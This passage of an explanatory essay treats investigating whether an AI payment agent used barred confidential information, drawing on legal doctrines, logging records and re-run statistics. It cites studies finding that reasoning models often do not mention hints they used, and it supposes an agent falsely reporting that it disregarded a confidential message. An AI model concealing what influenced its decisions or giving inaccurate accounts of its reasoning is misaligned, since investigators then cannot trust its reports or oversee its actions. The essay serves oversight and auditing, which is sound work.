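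The independent-source rule depends on where the evidence came from, while harmless-error review depends on whether the result would have been the same without it. An agent that copies the right account details from a stranger's note fails the first test but can pass the second, because the user's request would have led to the same payment without the note.

The two tests overlap, since *Murray* required a judge to decide what the agents would have done if they had not seen the bales. Harmless-error review is also partly about what actually happened. In *Sullivan v. Louisiana*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1993) wrote that the question is whether the actual verdict was "surely unattributable to the error", not whether another trial would have produced the same one.

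Which test matters more for an agent depends on why the information is barred. If last year's note about account D is barred because it is out of date, proof that it didn't change the payment resolves most of the concern. But using the insolvency message to choose the payment date would break the confidentiality agreement even if the agent would have chosen the same date anyway.

### What the agent's explanation is worth

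An investigator could read the agent's reasoning or ask it whether the message affected its decision. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested how often such reasoning reveals the use of a hint. The researchers gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and examined cases in which the hint had changed the answer. One type of hint stated that someone had gained unauthorized access to the system and gave the supposedly correct answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using this type 41% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 19%. Across all types of hint, Claude mentioned using the hint 25% of the time, and R1 39%.

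An explanation that admits using barred information is therefore much more informative than one that doesn't mention it. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the insolvency message affected the payment date. If the agent would mention a real influence 41% of the time and never invent one, its silence lowers that chance only to

0.59 ÷ (0.59 + 1) = 37%

At a rate of 19%, the chance falls only to 45%. Both models are now old, and an agent paying a bill may behave differently from a model answering test questions, so these figures only illustrate the reasoning.

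In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested whether models' reports about themselves change when only the surrounding language changes. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. They rated their own strain from 1 to 7 with each action. They could also use a tool that was described as clearing accumulated strain but did not make the task possible.

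After the models used this tool, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.39). A neutral tool had a smaller effect in every model. In a further test, the models were told to report only on the task's progress and to treat the tool's language as cosmetic. Ratings still fell significantly in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

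Szeider notes that the reports could have been accurate if the description changed something inside the models, much as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain. They would still be poor evidence about the task. The experiment did not test explanations of decisions, but it suggests that an agent ordered to disregard confidential messages might mislead an investigator by reporting that it had done so only because the order makes that the expected answer.

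### What a usable record contains

Because neither a witness's denial nor a model's explanation is enough, the company needs a record made while the agent was working:

| Entry | What the investigator can check | Example from the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Every input, with its provenance and time of arrival | When barred information entered the context, and which later notes drew on it | The insolvency message, and a summary the agent wrote after reading it |
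| The rule in force | Which decisions the information was barred from influencing | The authorization table, and a policy allowing payment on any day up to the due date |
| Each proposed action and the final one | Whether a decision changed after exposure | The date moved from the 10th to the 30th |
| The source of each part of the action | Which parts have an authorized source | Account B from the user, $4,200 from the invoice, no source for the date |
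| The model version, settings and tool results | Whether a re-run reproduces the original conditions | The same model and the same files |
| Re-runs without the barred item | How often the outcome changes | The share of runs that pay on the last day |

In an ordinary agent, the fourth entry can show only that a value matches an authorized source, because the model may have taken the value from elsewhere in its context. A system such as CaMeL provides better evidence because its interpreter tracks where each value came from.

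The proposed actions serve the same purpose as the prosecutors' sealed evidence in *North*. The agent can record a complete proposal after reading the user's request and the invoice, before it searches for anything else. If the final payment matches that proposal, the message did not cause the agent to choose that date, although it might have stopped the agent from changing the date for a legitimate reason. If the date differs from the proposal, the company has to explain why.

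The record will contain the confidential message, so the company should store the message text separately and let most reviewers see only an identifier, a time and a list of the notes derived from it.

### Re-running the payment

A re-run should start just before the agent opened the message and replace it with a harmless one. If the investigator deletes the message but leaves the agent's later summary in the context, the summary still contains the barred information. The D.C. Circuit (2011) described a similar difficulty in a manslaughter case whose main witnesses had read news reports that may have tainted their testimony. Prosecutors presented an edited version of the case to a second grand jury, which approved the charges, but the trial judge still had to hold a hearing on whether the charges were tainted.

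Re-runs can provide good evidence that the message did not affect whom the agent paid. If the agent pays account B in all of 300 independent re-runs without the message, the investigator can be 95% confident that it would pay anyone else less than about 1% of the time.

The date is harder to check because the agent doesn't always choose the same one. Suppose it waits until the last day in 60% of re-runs with the message and 40% without it. We would then learn almost nothing about the original payment from a single re-run without the message, since the agent might wait or pay early with or without it. Fixing the software's random seed makes a run repeatable but doesn't solve this problem, because replacing the message also changes the probabilities from which the model's later words are drawn.

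Even thousands of re-runs can't determine whether the message caused this particular delay. If the message never makes the agent pay sooner, it causes 20 of every 60 last-day payments, so there is a one-in-three chance that it caused this one. But the same percentages would appear if the message reversed every decision. Of every 100 runs, the 60 that would have paid early would now wait and the 40 that would have waited would now pay early, so the message would have caused every last-day payment. The true share could be anywhere from a third to all of them, because nobody can observe the same run both with and without the message.

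Equal percentages would not fully rule out the message's influence either, because opposite effects can cancel out, as they can among jurors. If the company has accepted a burden like the one in *Kastigar*, it needs other evidence that the date was independent of the message, such as a proposal for the same date made before the agent opened the message.
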